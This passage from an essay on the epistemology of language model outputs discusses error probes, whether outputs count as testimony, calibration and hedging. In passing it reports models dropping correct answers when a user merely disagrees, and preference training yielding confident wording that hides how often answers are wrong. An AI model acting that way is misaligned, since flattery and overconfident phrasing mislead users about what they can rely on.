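However, a useful probe need not use the states of the model that gave the answer. Tan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B's answers through other models and trained probes on those models' states. On self-consistent errors about science, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for a probe on a model with 3 billion weights and 0.87 for a probe on one with 70 billion. Different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a larger Qwen model made self-consistent errors. So Omar could gain about as much from a probe on a second model as from a probe on the first,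 and the success of a probe on Qwen's states doesn't show that Qwen has any special information about itself.

### Is an output testimony?

People believe much of what others tell them without checking the speakers' track records. On some accounts of testimony, they are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. If a model's outputs were testimony, Leah and Omar might be entitled to believe "It opened in 1826" even if they knew nothing else about the model.

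Testimony ordinarily involves assertion. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Sanctions are needed because assertion is a social practice with norms. If a friend gives Leah the wrong date, Leah can complain or stop taking her word for things, which gives the friend a reason to be careful. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but they think such a model still can't be sanctioned.

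Training penalises false answers and changes what a model does later, which could be seen as developers sanctioning the model. But recalibrating a thermometer also changes its later readings, and nobody would call that a sanction. Anyone who holds that training is a sanction would have to explain why it is more like blaming a friend than adjusting an instrument.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's idea of conversational scorekeeping. Leah might treat "It opened in 1826" as a claim that rules out 1827 and that someone should be able to defend. Fenoglio argues that only Leah is keeping score, and that Model C neither tracks her commitments nor undertakes any of its own.

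For Fenoglio, even if Model D's "almost certainly" always matched its signal, the phrase would not be a commitment unless Model D had a place in a practice where others could challenge and sanction it. This criterion is "positional", so evidence about behaviour alone could not satisfy it, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a place. If Fenoglio is right, a developer who has scored a model's answers may not be able to credit it with knowledge in Brandom's sense, because it would not understand claims as moves in this practice. She could still use its answers as reliable signs, as people use thermometers.

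*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) is more permissive. It suggests setting aside the features of assertion peculiar to humans and looking for a notion that also fits machines. On one theory it lists, to assert something is to commit to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. Chatbots often withdraw claims. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling 2025) quotes an exchange in which one gave the current time in Tokyo, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. But models also abandon right answers when someone merely disagrees. A model that withdraws claims whether or not anyone has shown them to be wrong does not keep that commitment very well.

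The dispute affects what a user may assume by default. Hila holds that passing on knowledge depends on internalist standards, which would make it hard for Leah to learn from a source that has no reasons of its own. That seems too strong, because people learn from tracks in snow. But learning from tracks requires some knowledge of animals, and relying on a model as an instrument likewise requires some evidence that it works. If outputs are not testimony, a user who sees only the answer has little evidence beyond her general experience of chatbots.

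A person can also vouch for the output. Butlin and Viebahn discuss using AI systems to make proxy assertions on behalf of humans. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) similarly proposes that journals require a "guarantor", an identifiable person who vouches for a manuscript's claims and sources, however much of it an AI drafted, and accepts professional consequences if they are wrong. Readers can then rely on the guarantor's word, but she adds warrant mainly by checking the claims. If she signed every output without reading it, readers could hold her responsible for errors but would have no better reason to believe the text.

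### Wording that outruns the support

Even if outputs are not testimony, they sound like it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than the identity of its sources or the evidence against it. A model could therefore reproduce an encyclopedia's confident tone without retaining the grounds for that confidence.

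DeVilling argues that training on human preferences makes this worse. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which tends to be fluent and sure of itself. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 50 trivia answers with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so that it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it writes every answer as "The answer is X", and users have no way to see that 15 of them are wrong. DeVilling proposes judging outputs by a ratio:

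Φ = confidence of the wording / strength of the supporting evidence

A value near 1 would mean that the wording suits the evidence, and a much larger value would mean that it overreaches. DeVilling admits that nobody yet has a good measure of the denominator, and the paper is a conceptual argument with no new data.

The harm in DeVilling's example depends on what readers take plain wording to mean. Suppose Omar has a friend who says "I think" whenever she is unsure. Her plain statements are right 95% of the time and her hedged ones 50% of the time. When she says "It opened in 1826", the missing "I think" is evidence that the date is right, because she would have hedged if she had been unsure. If Omar reads Model B's plain answers the same way, he will expect 95% of them to be right, but only 70% are. The signal was absent when Model B wrote "It opened in 1826", but it would have written the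 same sentence with the signal present, so the difference it encoded does not protect Omar.

Model C also never states how reliable its answers are, but its outputs are much less misleading. It withholds doubtful answers, so its plain statements are right 93% of the time, nearly as often as the friend's. Leaving reliability unstated is most misleading when neither the wording nor the decision to answer depends on the reliability signal.

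More hedging would not necessarily help. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent language models. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds cautious without tying a claim to any evidence.

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
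|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Divergence score | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The divergence score is meant to measure how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its support:

divergence = rhetorical devices per sentence × performed hesitancy / (genuine markers + 1)

The models scored highest, partly because they used performed hesitancy about twice as often as the people did. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, because adding 1 to the denominator makes it 1.283 for experts and 1.242 for models, a difference of only about 3%. The score therefore mostly reflects ornate writing combined with empty caution. It also measures only wording, since Bakhshi did not compare the essays' claims with the evidence for them. A language model can do the labelling, but Bakhshi did not establish its reliability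 against human coders. The models' prompts also included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers did not receive. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could equally have encouraged it.

Models can hedge too little, as DeVilling complains, and still use more empty hedges, as Bakhshi found. A reader needs hedges to appear more often on claims that are more likely to be wrong, and neither paper measured whether they do.

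*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that a model's words about itself have this connection. Šekrst traced the formula chatbots use to deny being conscious and found it almost absent from the huge body of text they first learn from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Such a set phrase may reflect those examples rather than anything the model has detected about itself. Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence only if it meets conditions of reference and causation. The same conditions would apply when a model puts "probably" in front of an answer.

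Suppose Model B writes "probably" before 300 of its 1,000 answers. If it hedges at random, about 70% of the hedged answers will be right, the same as the rest. If it hedges exactly when the signal is absent, 17% of the hedged answers will be right, compared with 93% of the others.
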